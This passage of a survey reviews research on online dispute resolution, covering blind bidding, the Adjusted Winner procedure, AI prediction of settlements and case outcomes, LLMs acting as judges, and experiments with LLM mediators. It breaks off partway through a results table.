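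Babcock and Landeo got more favourable results when they tested Gertner and Miller's idea in an experiment, also titled *Settlement escrows* (2004). Settlement rates were significantly higher when participants who were uncertain about each other had an escrow as well as ordinary bargaining. The two findings are compatible because Babcock and Landeo compared bargaining with and without secret offers, while the French team compared secret offers with and without a band. Secret offers seem to help much more than a looser rule for declaring a match.

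People may also shade their bids when it does them no good. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012), 40 students bargained for 50 rounds under the scheme in which each side settles at the other's figure and the experimenters cover the difference. An earlier experiment had found that this bonus produced more agreements, but far fewer than theory predicted, and its participants might have misunderstood the payoffs. Parco and Murphy therefore told the students that their own bids affected only whether they reached a deal, and the students still shaded. The experiment was small, with two groups of twenty, but it suggests that a platform can't count on honest bids even when its rules make honesty the best strategy.

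### Dividing points over several issues

When money is the only issue, whatever one side gains the other loses. With more than one issue, both sides may gain, because each can give way on what matters less to it. In preference software, each party enters how much every issue matters to it, usually in points, and the software then searches for a package that scores well for both.

The Adjusted Winner procedure, devised by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, is the easiest to follow. Each side divides 100 points among the items in dispute, such as the house and the savings in a divorce. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes what follows in two phases. First, each item goes to whoever put more points on it. Then the party who is ahead gives up part of an item, starting with the one the two sides value most similarly, until both have the same number of points.

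| | Anna's points | Ben's points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 75 | 50 | Anna keeps four-fifths, Ben gets one-fifth |
| Savings | 25 | 50 | Ben gets all |
| Points received | 60 | 60 | |

In the first phase Anna gets the house, worth 75 points to her, and Ben gets the savings, worth 50 to him. Anna then gives up a fifth of the house, which lowers her total by 15 points and raises Ben's by 10. Each ends with 60 points, while splitting everything in half would have given each 50. On the points they entered, neither would prefer the other's share, and no other division would give one of them more without giving the other less. The procedure never splits more than one item. New York University patented it and licensed it to the company Fair Outcomes.

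These guarantees hold only for the points the parties enter. If Anna learns that Ben will put 50 points on the house, she can enter 51 for the house and 49 for the savings. The software then lets her keep 99 percent of the house. By the points entered, each of them has about 50.5, but Anna's share is worth about 74 by her true values. Her trick is risky, because if Ben enters 52 for the house instead, he gets almost all of it and she ends up with about 27 points by her true values. If she had entered her true values, she would have received at least half the total by those values, whatever Ben did.

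Aziz and colleagues examined what happens when both sides bid strategically. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, there may be no pair of entries that both sides would keep after seeing the other's. Under a different rule, such pairs always exist, and the settlements they produce are free of waste and have a combined value of at least three-quarters of the best possible. The procedure therefore still works when parties bid strategically, but it no longer guarantees the even split in the table.

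Smartsettle handles more complicated negotiations. Its developers, Thiessen and Holt (2017), write that it uses eight patented optimisation algorithms and keeps each party's preferences confidential while the server suggests outcomes. The software calculates from numbers that the parties supply, though Thiessen and Holt call this "artificial intelligence at its best". In 2017 the part that would depend on historical knowledge was still in development. Software of this kind can also keep looking for a better package after the parties have agreed on one, which is called post-settlement settlement.

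*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) describes Family Winner, the Australian divorce program, as game-theoretic, with the couple dividing the dispute through repeated offers. The paper traces a similar idea to an older system, ICANS, in which parties state their preferences and approach agreement step by step.

### Numbers that people may not have

All these programs need users to enter honest numbers, and experiments suggest they often don't. In the laboratory studies in *Fair cake-cutting in practice* (2022), participants who met repeatedly learned each other's preferences and used them to get a larger share. This removed the formal guarantee that nobody would envy the other's share, although the procedures designed to prevent envy still seemed fairer than the simpler ones. In *The Limitations of Fair Division*, Schneider and Krämer compared two relatives of Adjusted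 Winner with the old method in which one person divides and the other chooses. Participants largely preferred one of the newer methods, but both lost their advantage once people could depart from the prescribed steps. Divorcing spouses who use such software can also depart from the steps, for example by calling a lawyer.

The numbers must also be stable, but even a sincere person's numbers may change. The injured driver's limit of $38,000 rests on a guess of 80 percent. If a lawyer lowers that guess to 70 percent, the limit falls to $32,000, a change as large as the whole bargaining zone. Adjusted Winner also adds up points as if each item had a fixed value, regardless of how the other items are settled. Anna may want the house only if the children live with her, so 75 points is right under one custody arrangement and far too many under another. An LLM that proposes settlements can work from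 what people write instead of asking for points, but it has to infer how much each issue matters.

A second issue can still encourage honesty, under conditions economists have identified. *Strategy-proof Multi-Issue Mediation* (Kesten and Özyurt, 2024) gives an example in which a buyer and a seller each value an object at either 0.2 or 0.6, and share a further 0.4 if they agree. The procedure gives more of the 0.4 to whoever does worse on price. When the buyer's value is 0.6, a seller whose value is 0.2 can raise the price from 0.4 to 0.6 by claiming a value of 0.6, but then receives 0.2 less of the extra amount and so gains nothing. The same lie prevents a deal if the buyer's value is 0.2.

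The example has only two possible values for each side, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would not apply to it even without the pot. The general result doesn't depend on this simplification, but it does require a second issue that both sides are known to be willing to settle on any terms, with enough possible divisions to offset every concession on the first. The published version of *Strategy-Proof Multi-Issue Mediation* calls the key condition "quid pro quo", meaning roughly that a better result on one issue can make up for a worse one on the other. Many disputes over a single sum have no such second issue. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study the related question of when two people with two assets can trade efficiently without a subsidy.

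### Two experiments registered in 2026

Hakimov and colleagues (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered a test of features that real platforms have added to blind bidding. Registering an experiment means recording its design publicly so that researchers can't quietly change the question later. Pairs of online participants divide 100 points, worth £0.02 each. Each participant has a private fallback, or reservation point, drawn at random between 0 and 100, which they receive if there is no deal. A deal is possible when the two fallbacks add up to less than 100. The researchers planned for 800 participants in each of four groups.

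The first group bargains directly, making and accepting offers. In the second, each person submits a request, and if the requests add up to 100 or less, the platform recommends that each get their request plus half of what is left. Both must then accept. The third group works the same way, but if the requests add up to more than 100, people get one chance to revise them.

The fourth group's platform is closer to the third-generation tools. When the requests add up to more than the total available, it in effect assumes that people have asked for more than their real fallbacks, and it estimates those fallbacks using a statistical model fitted to the second group's bids. Suppose two people ask for 60 and 55, and the model estimates fallbacks of 35 and 45. That leaves 20 points, which the platform splits equally, so it recommends 45 and 55.

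People might shade their bids more once software begins correcting for shading. The only finding so far, from an update of July 8, 2026, is that bids in the fourth group did not differ significantly from those in the second. The researchers therefore dropped a plan to retrain the model on the new bids. They instead added 600 participants and a correction 50 percent larger, so that a request of 60 with an estimated fallback of 35 counts as 22.5. Participants see the same instructions and screens as before. The registration does not yet give agreement rates or payoffs, which would show whether the correction helps. Each participant also plays only four rounds, whereas an insurance company with thousands of claims would have much longer to learn how the software treats its bids.

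The other trial, *An experiment on algorithmic mediation* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), by Sukran Dinc, Onur Kesten and Selcuk Ozyurt, uses the procedure from Kesten and Özyurt's work. It tests whether a fixed algorithm narrows or widens the differences between men's and women's results. The researchers plan to have 240 people negotiate through the algorithm and 240 bargain freely, for ten rounds each. Half of each group will see profile cues that reveal the other person's gender. The researchers will record how far people's demands exceed their fallbacks, how often they agree, and how evenly they share the gains. The trial is designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could miss a small gender gap that would still matter on a platform with millions of cases. It runs until March 2027, and the registration, last updated in September 2026, includes no results.

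## Tests on case files: predicting outcomes and settlement figures

Prediction software estimates how a case would end, and a party that believes the estimate may change what it is willing to accept. Bidding software does not evaluate either side's opinion of its own case.

### How a forecast can produce a settlement

Suppose a sales agent sues a former employer for $40,000 in unpaid commission, and a trial would cost each side $6,000. The agent estimates a 90 percent chance of winning, but the employer thinks the agent has a 40 percent chance. The agent will therefore settle for no less than $30,000 (90 percent of $40,000, less $6,000), and the employer will pay at most $22,000 (40 percent of $40,000, plus $6,000). There is no bargaining zone, so the case goes to court.

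If both see a forecast of 65 percent and believe it, the agent would accept as little as $20,000 and the employer would pay up to $32,000, so they could settle anywhere between those figures. A deal is still possible if each moves only halfway towards the forecast, because the agent's minimum is then $25,000 and the employer's maximum is $27,000.

In a standard economic model, published by George Priest and Benjamin Klein in 1984, a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ enough to outweigh what they would save by settling. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) cites the model alongside studies which found that litigants and their lawyers tend to be overconfident. If overconfidence prevents settlements, a forecast from someone with no stake in the case could lead some disputes to settle.

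The forecast has to be accurate, though, and researchers usually test this on cases that have already ended. They train a model on some of the cases, hide the outcomes of the others, and count how many of those outcomes the model predicts correctly.

### Ten thousand Japanese complaints

Tamura (2026), in *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR*, ran such a test on complaints against Japanese financial firms. Industry bodies for insurers, banks and securities dealers run dispute resolution schemes and publish short records of their cases. Tamura, who works at the Nomura Research Institute, collected 10,307 of these records, and 4,849 of the cases (47 percent) ended in a settlement. Each record contains the customer's claim and the firm's reply, both a little over 200 characters long.

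An existing Japanese language model called LUKE turns each of the two texts into a list of numbers, and a further layer combines the lists into a probability that the case settled. In a second version, the same model is also trained to assign the cause of the dispute one of sixteen labels, such as "insufficient explanation" or "unauthorized actions". Only 3,042 records had a label, so training skipped this task for the rest.

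Tamura scores the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low unless both are high. Precision is the share of predicted settlements that happened, and recall is the share of actual settlements that the model predicted. If 90 cases settle and a model predicts 100 settlements, 70 of them correctly, its precision is 0.70, its recall is 0.78 and its F1 is 0.74.

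Learning the cause of the dispute raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.73. Tamura also tried GPT-5, an LLM from OpenAI, without training it on the records. It scored 0.75 when prompted with the two sides' claims and the five most similar earlier cases with their outcomes. The table also includes the score for predicting a settlement every time, calculated from the share of cases that settled.

| Cases | Share settled | Always predicting a settlement | Trained model | GPT-5 with five similar cases |
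|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47.0% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Life insurance | 27.9% | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Banking | 62.8% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Securities | 60.0% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Always predicting a settlement scores higher than both systems on banking complaints and higher than GPT-5 on securities. This assumes that Tamura's scores are ordinary F1 for the settled cases, which is unclear from the paper. If they average the F1 for settled and unsettled cases, always predicting a settlement would score only about 0.4, and both systems would look much better. Either way, an F1 of 0.73 doesn't mean that the model gets 73 percent of cases right.

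The trained model beats GPT-5 by the widest margin on securities disputes, 0.80 to 0.71. Tamura suggests that these disputes vary so much that the search found few similar earlier cases to use as examples. That may explain why the search didn't help GPT-5, but not why it scored only 0.72 without examples. The prompt's instruction to answer "unlikely to settle" when in doubt may be part of the reason, since 60 percent of securities cases settle, though the same instruction did less harm on banking disputes.

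Small differences between these scores may also be noise. GPT-5 without examples makes no use of the training records, yet Tamura reports its score on securities cases as 0.72 in one comparison and 0.75 in another. The gain from learning the cause of the dispute is also 0.03, but it appeared in every industry Tamura tested, which makes it more believable than a single result of that size.

### When the text gives away the answer

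The Japanese records are public, so GPT-5's training data may have included some of them, along with their outcomes. Tamura acknowledges this and says a proper test would use cases published after the training ended.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives an example of such exposure from an American social security appeal decided in 2018. An LLM given a hint about the cutoff date predicted the result correctly and with complete certainty, but it had remembered the ruling: all five factual claims in its reasoning described the court's decision. When the researchers blocked every court record from after the cutoff, its estimate moved from 0 to 15 percent, still close to the actual result. The paper also found less of this contamination in legal cases than in its other subjects, because precedents and procedural history from years earlier were enough to predict most of them.

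A case record can still hint at the outcome after the outcome itself is removed, because someone usually wrote the rest of it after the case was over. Judges writing up a decision choose and phrase the facts to support it. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such hints help a model, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. The models saw only a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, which an earlier team had designed to leave out the outcome. Human reviewers still found hints of the result in about a quarter of the test claims.

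Watson and colleagues then had an LLM pick out, from the 5,000 three-word phrases their best simple model relied on, those that might reveal the decision. It picked 200, such as "respondents failed to". A model trained on only these 200 phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students specialising in employment law, who had the full summaries. The model could rely on the wording tribunals use when an employer has lost, whereas the students were trying to judge the merits.

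When the researchers in the same study removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, its score hardly fell, so they conclude that the texts also contain legitimate clues. This is plausible, but the list of phrases was rough. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the LLM on only 53 percent of them, barely more than chance for a yes-or-no question. The model may have kept its score partly because other revealing phrases remained in the texts.

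Tamura left out the case and decision summaries because they often state the result. The claims could still contain hints, since whoever shortened them to a couple of hundred characters could have known how the case ended.

Lera and colleagues avoided the problem by working from court files as they grew. They used 102,721 civil cases from American federal and state courts, with 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was in the file by then. It made these estimates by finding the most similar cases that had already ended. The researchers trained it on the earliest 80 percent of cases and tested it on the rest.

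The model's top choice was right 61 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for always predicting that the plaintiff would lose. It can recognise easy cases, since it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time when it put the chance of a win or a loss above 90 percent. It did worst on business, property and intellectual property disputes, and extra detail about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved its forecasts mainly where they were already good. After the researchers allowed for the length of the case, forecasts did not become more certain as the file grew. This makes prediction less useful for settlement, because the parties who most need an outside estimate tend to have the cases that are hardest to predict.

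### Twelve disputes and a settlement figure

Mediators often prefer a settlement figure to a probability. In *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a post on the Kluwer Mediation Blog, the British civil and commercial mediator Bruce Greig (2025) describes a series of prompts for getting an LLM to calculate one. The model summarises the dispute, lists the possible results of a trial, estimates the probability of each, works out the expected value and suggests a settlement figure. Greig ran this on the documents from twelve anonymised disputes, and in all twelve the model's figure was within 10 percent of the actual settlement.

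The result is striking, and the model probably wasn't recalling the settlements from its training data, because settlements of this kind are usually private. But Greig says the model did this only after he had "finessed the prompts with sufficient care". He does not say whether he refined them on other disputes or on the same twelve.

If he used the same twelve disputes, the result shows that someone can find prompts that fit them, but not that the prompts will work on the next one. Suppose a set of prompts comes within 10 percent of the real settlement in four disputes out of five. It would do so in all twelve about 7 percent of the time. Someone who tried twenty such versions, with independent results, would have about a three in four chance of finding at least one with a perfect score. Real versions of a prompt resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but trying more versions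 still raises it. Someone who adjusts the prompts after each miss, knowing the right answer, has a better chance still.

Twelve disputes is a small test even for prompts that nobody adjusted. A tool that came within 10 percent only 78 percent of the time would still do so in all twelve disputes of a fresh test about once in twenty tries. That accuracy might be good enough for a mediator who wants a starting point, but the tool would miss by more than 10 percent in about one dispute in five.

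A comparison with a simpler method would also help. If the documents included each side's last offer, the midpoint might have come close too. Greig now runs an experimental service, Claudius ADR, that uses this approach, so he has a reason to be enthusiastic about it and an easy way to test it. He could keep the prompts unchanged, record a figure for each new dispute before the parties settle, and publish every figure.

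Greig doubts that parties would accept the number anyway. He writes that people come to trust an offer because they have spent a long day learning that they won't get a better one.

### Models in the judge's seat

Predicting a decision and making one are different tasks, but LLM tools tend to leave unclear which one they are doing. If a model suggests $45 for a cracked camera, that figure may be an estimate of what an arbitrator would award or a judgment about what seems right. Two studies from 2026 asked LLMs to decide cases rather than predict their outcomes.

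*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests whether better advocates win more often. It uses fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges disagreed, so that a competent lawyer could defend either answer. Four LLMs of differing skill (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote 1,200 arguments in all, covering both sides of each case. Then 20 AI judges, built from six companies' models with different amounts of reasoning, read one argument from each side and picked a winner. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so if their skill had no effect on a judge, each would win about half the time.

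None of the judges did. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

Some of this is proper, since a judge should listen to arguments and a strong advocate may raise a good point that the other missed. Suttle and Lillis found weak signs of that. An advocate model given the arguments from the real case beat the same model without them in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But the LLM judges also seem to have responded to things that lawyers don't value. They consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, while neither of two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments for the same side ranked them last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so human opinion is not a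 firm standard here either.

The effect of order is harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the two sides swapped and nothing else changed. The winner changed in 11 percent of trials for the most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58 percent for the least consistent, a small GPT-5 model with its reasoning turned down. The small model was apparently close to guessing, even though it had been among the least persuadable judges in the main test. Anyone choosing a neutral tool because advocates can't sway it should first check whether order changes its decisions.

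The experiment deliberately used hard cases and had no human judges decide them, so it doesn't show whether people would do better. A platform that must be neutral can easily run every case in both orders and send it to a person if the answers differ. Unequal advocacy is harder to fix, because the same facts may lead to a different result when the landlord has a good drafting tool and the tenant has a poor one.

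Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested a different weakness, sympathy. They repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Half the judges had a precedent that supported the conviction and half had one against it. The defendant was either remorseful and active in reconciliation or openly scornful of the tribunal. Only the precedent is legally relevant. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions of the case. They also had results from 91 law students.

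GPT-4o followed the precedent and showed no significant response to the defendant's character, while the judges responded mostly to character and little to precedent. They differed most when the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction all 25 times, the students about 90 percent of the time, and the judges only about 40 percent. GPT-4o also mentioned precedent in 99 percent of its written reasons, compared with 61 percent for the judges.

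GPT-4o applied the law and ignored what it was supposed to ignore, which a company selling a neutral tool might welcome, but Posner and Saran count it against the model. GPT-4o decided like the students, so calling it the better judge would mean that students are better judges than federal judges. Posner and Saran think experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule for good reason, though they concede that no objective standard shows who was right. Their argument is weakest for small disputes, where parties mostly want the same rule for everyone, but it matters for cases like a divorce, where the law deliberately leaves room for judgement.

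Even when the precedent favoured reversing the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it about three times in four. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards upholding the lower court's decision, as real appeal courts usually do. A dispute tool with a similar bias would favour whoever won the first decision.

They reran the test on newer models, and in twelve of fourteen runs the results were again closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy affected some of the newer models. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it saw only summaries of some documents, but this doesn't fit their design well, since GPT-4o received the full facts and briefs, which contained the details about the defendant. The least reassuring result came from GPT-4.1, which followed precedent at one setting of temperature, which controls how random the output is, but tended to do the opposite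 at a slightly lower setting.

These results come from a single case, and a hundred runs of one model can't stand in for a hundred judges. But a side experiment tested prediction directly by asking GPT-4o to estimate how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, although the real judges' votes varied widely. In the version where the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported conviction, a lawyer who relied on GPT-4o would have told the defendant to expect to lose, yet about 60 percent of the real judges voted to reverse. A model that ignores sympathy is probably better as a neutral but worse as a forecaster, because it has to predict the votes of judges who don't ignore it.

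### Fairness, and what people do with a forecast

A model that predicted past outcomes perfectly would also reproduce whatever was wrong with them. Lera and colleagues point out that American state courts deal mostly with small routine claims, often brought by companies that sue in bulk against people without lawyers. Some results may be predictable because of who the parties are. If tenants usually lose because they don't know which defence to raise, an accurate model will predict that the next tenant will lose too. The tenant may then accept a bad settlement, which becomes part of the data for the next model.

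The Japanese figures have the same problem. Complaints against life insurers settled less than half as often as those against banks. The insurers may have been in the right more often, or they may have been less willing to compromise. Tamura's model learns the pattern equally well either way. It also treats every settlement alike, whether the customer got nearly everything or a token payment.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether anyone acts on a forecast. The best evidence on this comes from Mexico's largest labour court, where Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2024), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, gave parties in live cases personalised predictions of how their cases would end. Settlement rates nearly doubled and cases took less time on average. But the predictions had an effect only when the worker was there to receive them in person. The study attributes this partly to a conflict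 of interest between workers and their private lawyers. A forecast that goes to the lawyer may never change the client's mind. An online platform could help by showing the forecast to both parties directly, provided they log in themselves instead of leaving it to their lawyers.

Some new products give the forecast to one side only. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced its Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the association's AI Arbitrator but involves no human arbitrator and issues no award. According to the association's *Resolution Simulator* page, a company or its lawyers upload both sides' claims, counterclaims and evidence. The software lists the issues, the user corrects the list and the summaries, and the software then produces an analysis and a non-binding decision like one an arbitrator might write. The association trained it on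 its own cases and awards, and planned to launch it in August for commercial and construction disputes that arbitrators decide on documents alone.

A company can learn a lot from a simulated decision before it spends money on a case, and a disappointing result may lead it to settle. One side chooses all the material, though the association calls the tool "Neutral by Design" because it weighs both sides' material evenly. Few companies will write their opponent's case as well as the opponent would, and Suttle and Lillis found that the quality of the argument can decide the result. A user could correct for this by making the other side's case as strong as possible. The announcement gives no figure for how often simulated decisions match real awards.

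In the commission dispute, suppose the agent starts with a realistic estimate of a 65 percent chance of winning and would accept $20,000, while the employer puts the agent's chance at 40 percent and would pay $22,000. They can settle. The agent's lawyer then runs a simulation with a weak version of the employer's defence, which makes the agent's chance look like 90 percent. The agent now wants at least $30,000, more than the employer would pay, and the case goes to trial.

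## Experiments with AI mediators and AI settlement proposals

A forecast estimates how a court might rule, but the two sides still have to negotiate. A mediator takes part in that negotiation. A facilitative mediator asks questions, restates what each side has said and leaves the terms of any settlement to the parties. An evaluative mediator also suggests solutions or gives an opinion on how strong each case is. LLMs can attempt either role. Researchers first asked readers to rate messages written by LLMs, and have since put LLMs into live conversations with people.

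### Messages that readers rated

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an experimental chat platform that uses GPT-4 in three ways. When a party types an angry message, the platform suggests a calmer version, and the party can send it, edit it or keep the original. When a human mediator presses a button, GPT-4 drafts a message, following any extra instructions, such as to ask whether the trading site offers insurance. GPT-4 can also write to the parties directly, without anyone reading the message first. The prompts are a few sentences long, and the mediation prompt instructs GPT-4 to stay neutral and guide the parties towards a settlement acceptable to both.

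The paper gives sample outputs but no test with users, and some of the samples have problems. In one, a person demands $1,000 back from the "worst friend ever" and says the friendship is over. GPT-4's calmer version includes the words "As friends, let's discuss this issue", which reverses what the sender meant. In another, about a camera that broke in the post, the mediator wants to ask only about the camera's model, value and condition. GPT-4's draft adds that part of the responsibility lies in the packaging, which sides with the buyer. A mediator can delete that sentence, but Westermann and colleagues see the most promise for unsupervised messages in disputes worth too little to pay a mediator, where nobody would check the drafts.

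Evidence from outside dispute resolution gives some support for rewording messages. Twitter found that about a third of users who saw a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply changed it or did not send it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which an LLM rephrased one person's messages in a heated political exchange. The other person had a better experience, but neither person's views changed.

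Tan and colleagues tested the quality of an LLM's mediation messages in 2024. They wrote 50 disputes of four messages each, about matters such as lost parcels and noisy dogs, and made the parties in some of them angry, confused or deadlocked. For each dispute, one of the researchers and GPT-4o separately picked one to three interventions from a list of thirteen in a Canadian government guide, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. Each then wrote a message carrying out the interventions the researcher had picked. An evaluator compared the results without knowing which came from GPT-4o.

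Evaluators rated GPT-4o's choice of intervention as good as or better than the human's in 62 percent of the disputes, but that figure includes nine ties. They preferred GPT-4o's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, so the two were about level. GPT-4o did better on wording. Evaluators rated its message as good as or better than the human's in 84 percent of the disputes, and strictly better in 60 percent.

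Evaluators found GPT-4o's messages smoother and rated the human mediators lower for declaring who was at fault. In one dispute, a person refuses to take down an embarrassing photograph of someone else. The human mediator wrote that keeping it online was illegal and that it must be removed, while GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both people found funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which was better facilitative mediation. But if the human mediator was right about the law, the person in the photograph would have given up a legal right without being told about it.

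None of the people who wrote or judged the messages had training in mediation, and none was a native English speaker, so fluent prose may have strongly influenced the judgments. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), which compared interventions by people and by LLMs in online flame wars, adds a reason to distrust fluency. The LLMs' texts were far longer and denser, and scored about two standard deviations lower on a standard measure of readability. The human mediators asked more questions and more often addressed people as "you". Facilitative mediators rely mainly on questions, and an angry person may not finish reading a long message, even if a calm evaluator would rate it highly.

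Mediators also have to judge when to step in, because interrupting too early can irritate people who were about to agree. For *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (March 2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded role-plays of a dispute over a basketball jersey. After each exchange, GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10 how much the parties needed a mediator, without seeing how the dispute ended. Its scores averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that settled. The researchers also showed 106 raters an intervention by GPT-4 and one by a novice human for the same dispute, and 71 preferred GPT-4's.

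They then ran 98 live disputes with novice human mediators. The parties settled 81 percent of the time when the mediator stepped in and 77 percent when the mediator stayed silent, a difference too small to be meaningful. Afterwards they worked out where GPT-4o would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11 percent ended in impasse, compared with 29 percent in the other half. Hale and colleagues conclude that novices do better when they act like an LLM.

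Calm disputes could explain much of this gap. When nobody is angry, the novice and the model both stay silent, so their timing matches almost perfectly, and calm disputes tend to settle anyway. Closer agreement on the reasons for stepping in also went with fewer impasses, and that measure left out disputes where the novice never stepped in, so calmness may not explain everything. But no disputant in either part of the study received a message from an LLM.

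### Simulated disputants

Mediation is confidential, so researchers have few real transcripts to learn from. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 civil disputes, with LLMs playing the mediator and all the parties. The disputes came from a database of China's Supreme People's Court, which does not include the mediation conversations. In each simulation, the mediator identifies the points in dispute and proposes a solution with its legal basis, and the parties argue about it for up to five rounds. The mediation succeeds only if every party accepts the final version.

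With no special instructions, 82 percent succeeded. When the researchers told one party to compete, meaning to put its own interests first, the rate fell to 29 percent, and when they told all parties to compete, it fell to 11 percent. When they told all parties to compromise, 99 percent succeeded. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop from 29 to 11 percent to group polarization, a theory from social psychology that like-minded people push one another to extremes.

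Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figure without the theory. If each dispute has two parties who decide independently, a success rate of 82 percent means that an ordinary party accepts about 91 percent of the time. If one competing party brings the rate down to 29 percent, that party must accept about 32 percent of the time. Two such parties would both accept in about 10 percent of disputes.

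The more basic problem is that an LLM told to compete will do so, drawing on what it has learned about competitive people. Agreement with an established theory may therefore only mean that the theory was in the training data. One result of the simulation is still worth testing on real people. Simulated parties told to put others first accepted 97 percent of the time but rated their satisfaction at only 53 out of 100, and a platform that only counted settlements would miss this low satisfaction.

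Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to check how realistic the simulated mediations were. For 20 of the disputes, the experts wrote out how the mediation might have gone, and comparisons between their versions and the simulated ones mostly ended in ties. Both versions were invented because the real conversations weren't available. An LLM also judged how satisfied the parties were, but its agreement with the experts was weak (a Cohen's kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experts agreed with each other no better, at 0.34, so the problem may be the question rather than the LLM.

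The study also tested whether the mediator could name the applicable legal provisions, which the experts had already listed. The best model found 30 percent of them from memory and 36 percent with a legal search tool. This result does not depend on how well LLMs imitate people. Finding about a third of the provisions might be enough for a facilitative mediator, but an evaluative one that misses most of them could mislead both sides.

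Simulations are most useful for comparing designs before real people try them. In the simulation above, leaving out any stage of the mediation made results worse, while extra rounds of bargaining hardly helped. *ProMediate* (2025) tests AI mediators in simulated negotiations among several parties, where the mediator decides when to speak. A mediator designed with social skills in mind did better than a generic one and responded in about 4 seconds instead of 16. Neither simulation can show whether a person who feels cheated would listen to an AI mediator.

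### How both sides can gain in a refund dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) put an LLM mediator into live disputes, again using the jersey scenario. The buyer ordered the jersey for a sick nephew, thinks the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund (none, partial or full), whether each review stays up, and whether either side apologises.

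As in Adjusted Winner, each side divides 100 points among the issues. Its score is the sum, over all the issues, of the points it put on each one multiplied by how fully it got what it wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides, and walking away gives both sides a score of zero.

The buyer put 57 points on getting the refund, 16 on having the seller's review removed, 14 on keeping their own review up and 13 on receiving an apology. The average seller put 38.9 on avoiding the refund, 30.3 on having the buyer's review removed, 15.7 on keeping their own review up and 15.1 on receiving an apology. The table shows four possible deals based on these preferences.

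| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, both reviews kept, no apologies | 14.0 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| No refund, both reviews removed, both apologise | 29.0 | 84.3 | 113.3 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed, both apologise | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |
| Full refund, both reviews removed, both apologise | 86.0 | 45.4 | 131.4 |

In the first deal, the seller keeps the money and both sides are left with a bad review. Moving to the partial refund raises the buyer's score from 14 to about 58 and the seller's from about 55 to 65. The seller loses 35 points by giving up half the refund and their own review, but gains 45 from having the bad review removed and receiving an apology. When a trade like this benefits both sides, the benefit is called a joint gain. Preference software also looks for joint gains.

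The scoring makes such gains look easier than they are. The seller loses no points by apologising, but a seller who has done nothing wrong may find that the hardest part of the deal. The total score is also a poor guide to fairness. It is highest with a full refund only because the buyer put more points on the refund than the seller did, and a full refund leaves the seller worse off than in the first deal. A mediator who maximised the total would order a full refund every time, even if the buyer had misread the listing. The human mediators had a reason to favour full refunds, since their bonus grew with the share of the possible joint gains that the parties achieved.

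### An AI, a novice or no mediator

The 164 sellers were people recruited online, and GPT-4o played every buyer. In earlier recordings, impasses typically followed when a seller answered an angry buyer with anger, but many human buyers never got angry, so Hale and Gratch used a model to produce disputes that needed a mediator. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had another recruit with no training as the mediator, and some had no mediator. The mediators could see both sides' points and could write after every message. In the AI condition, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10, and a larger version wrote a message whenever the rating was above 7. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

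| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse | Seller's negative emotion after a mediator's message | Openings used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | 38% |
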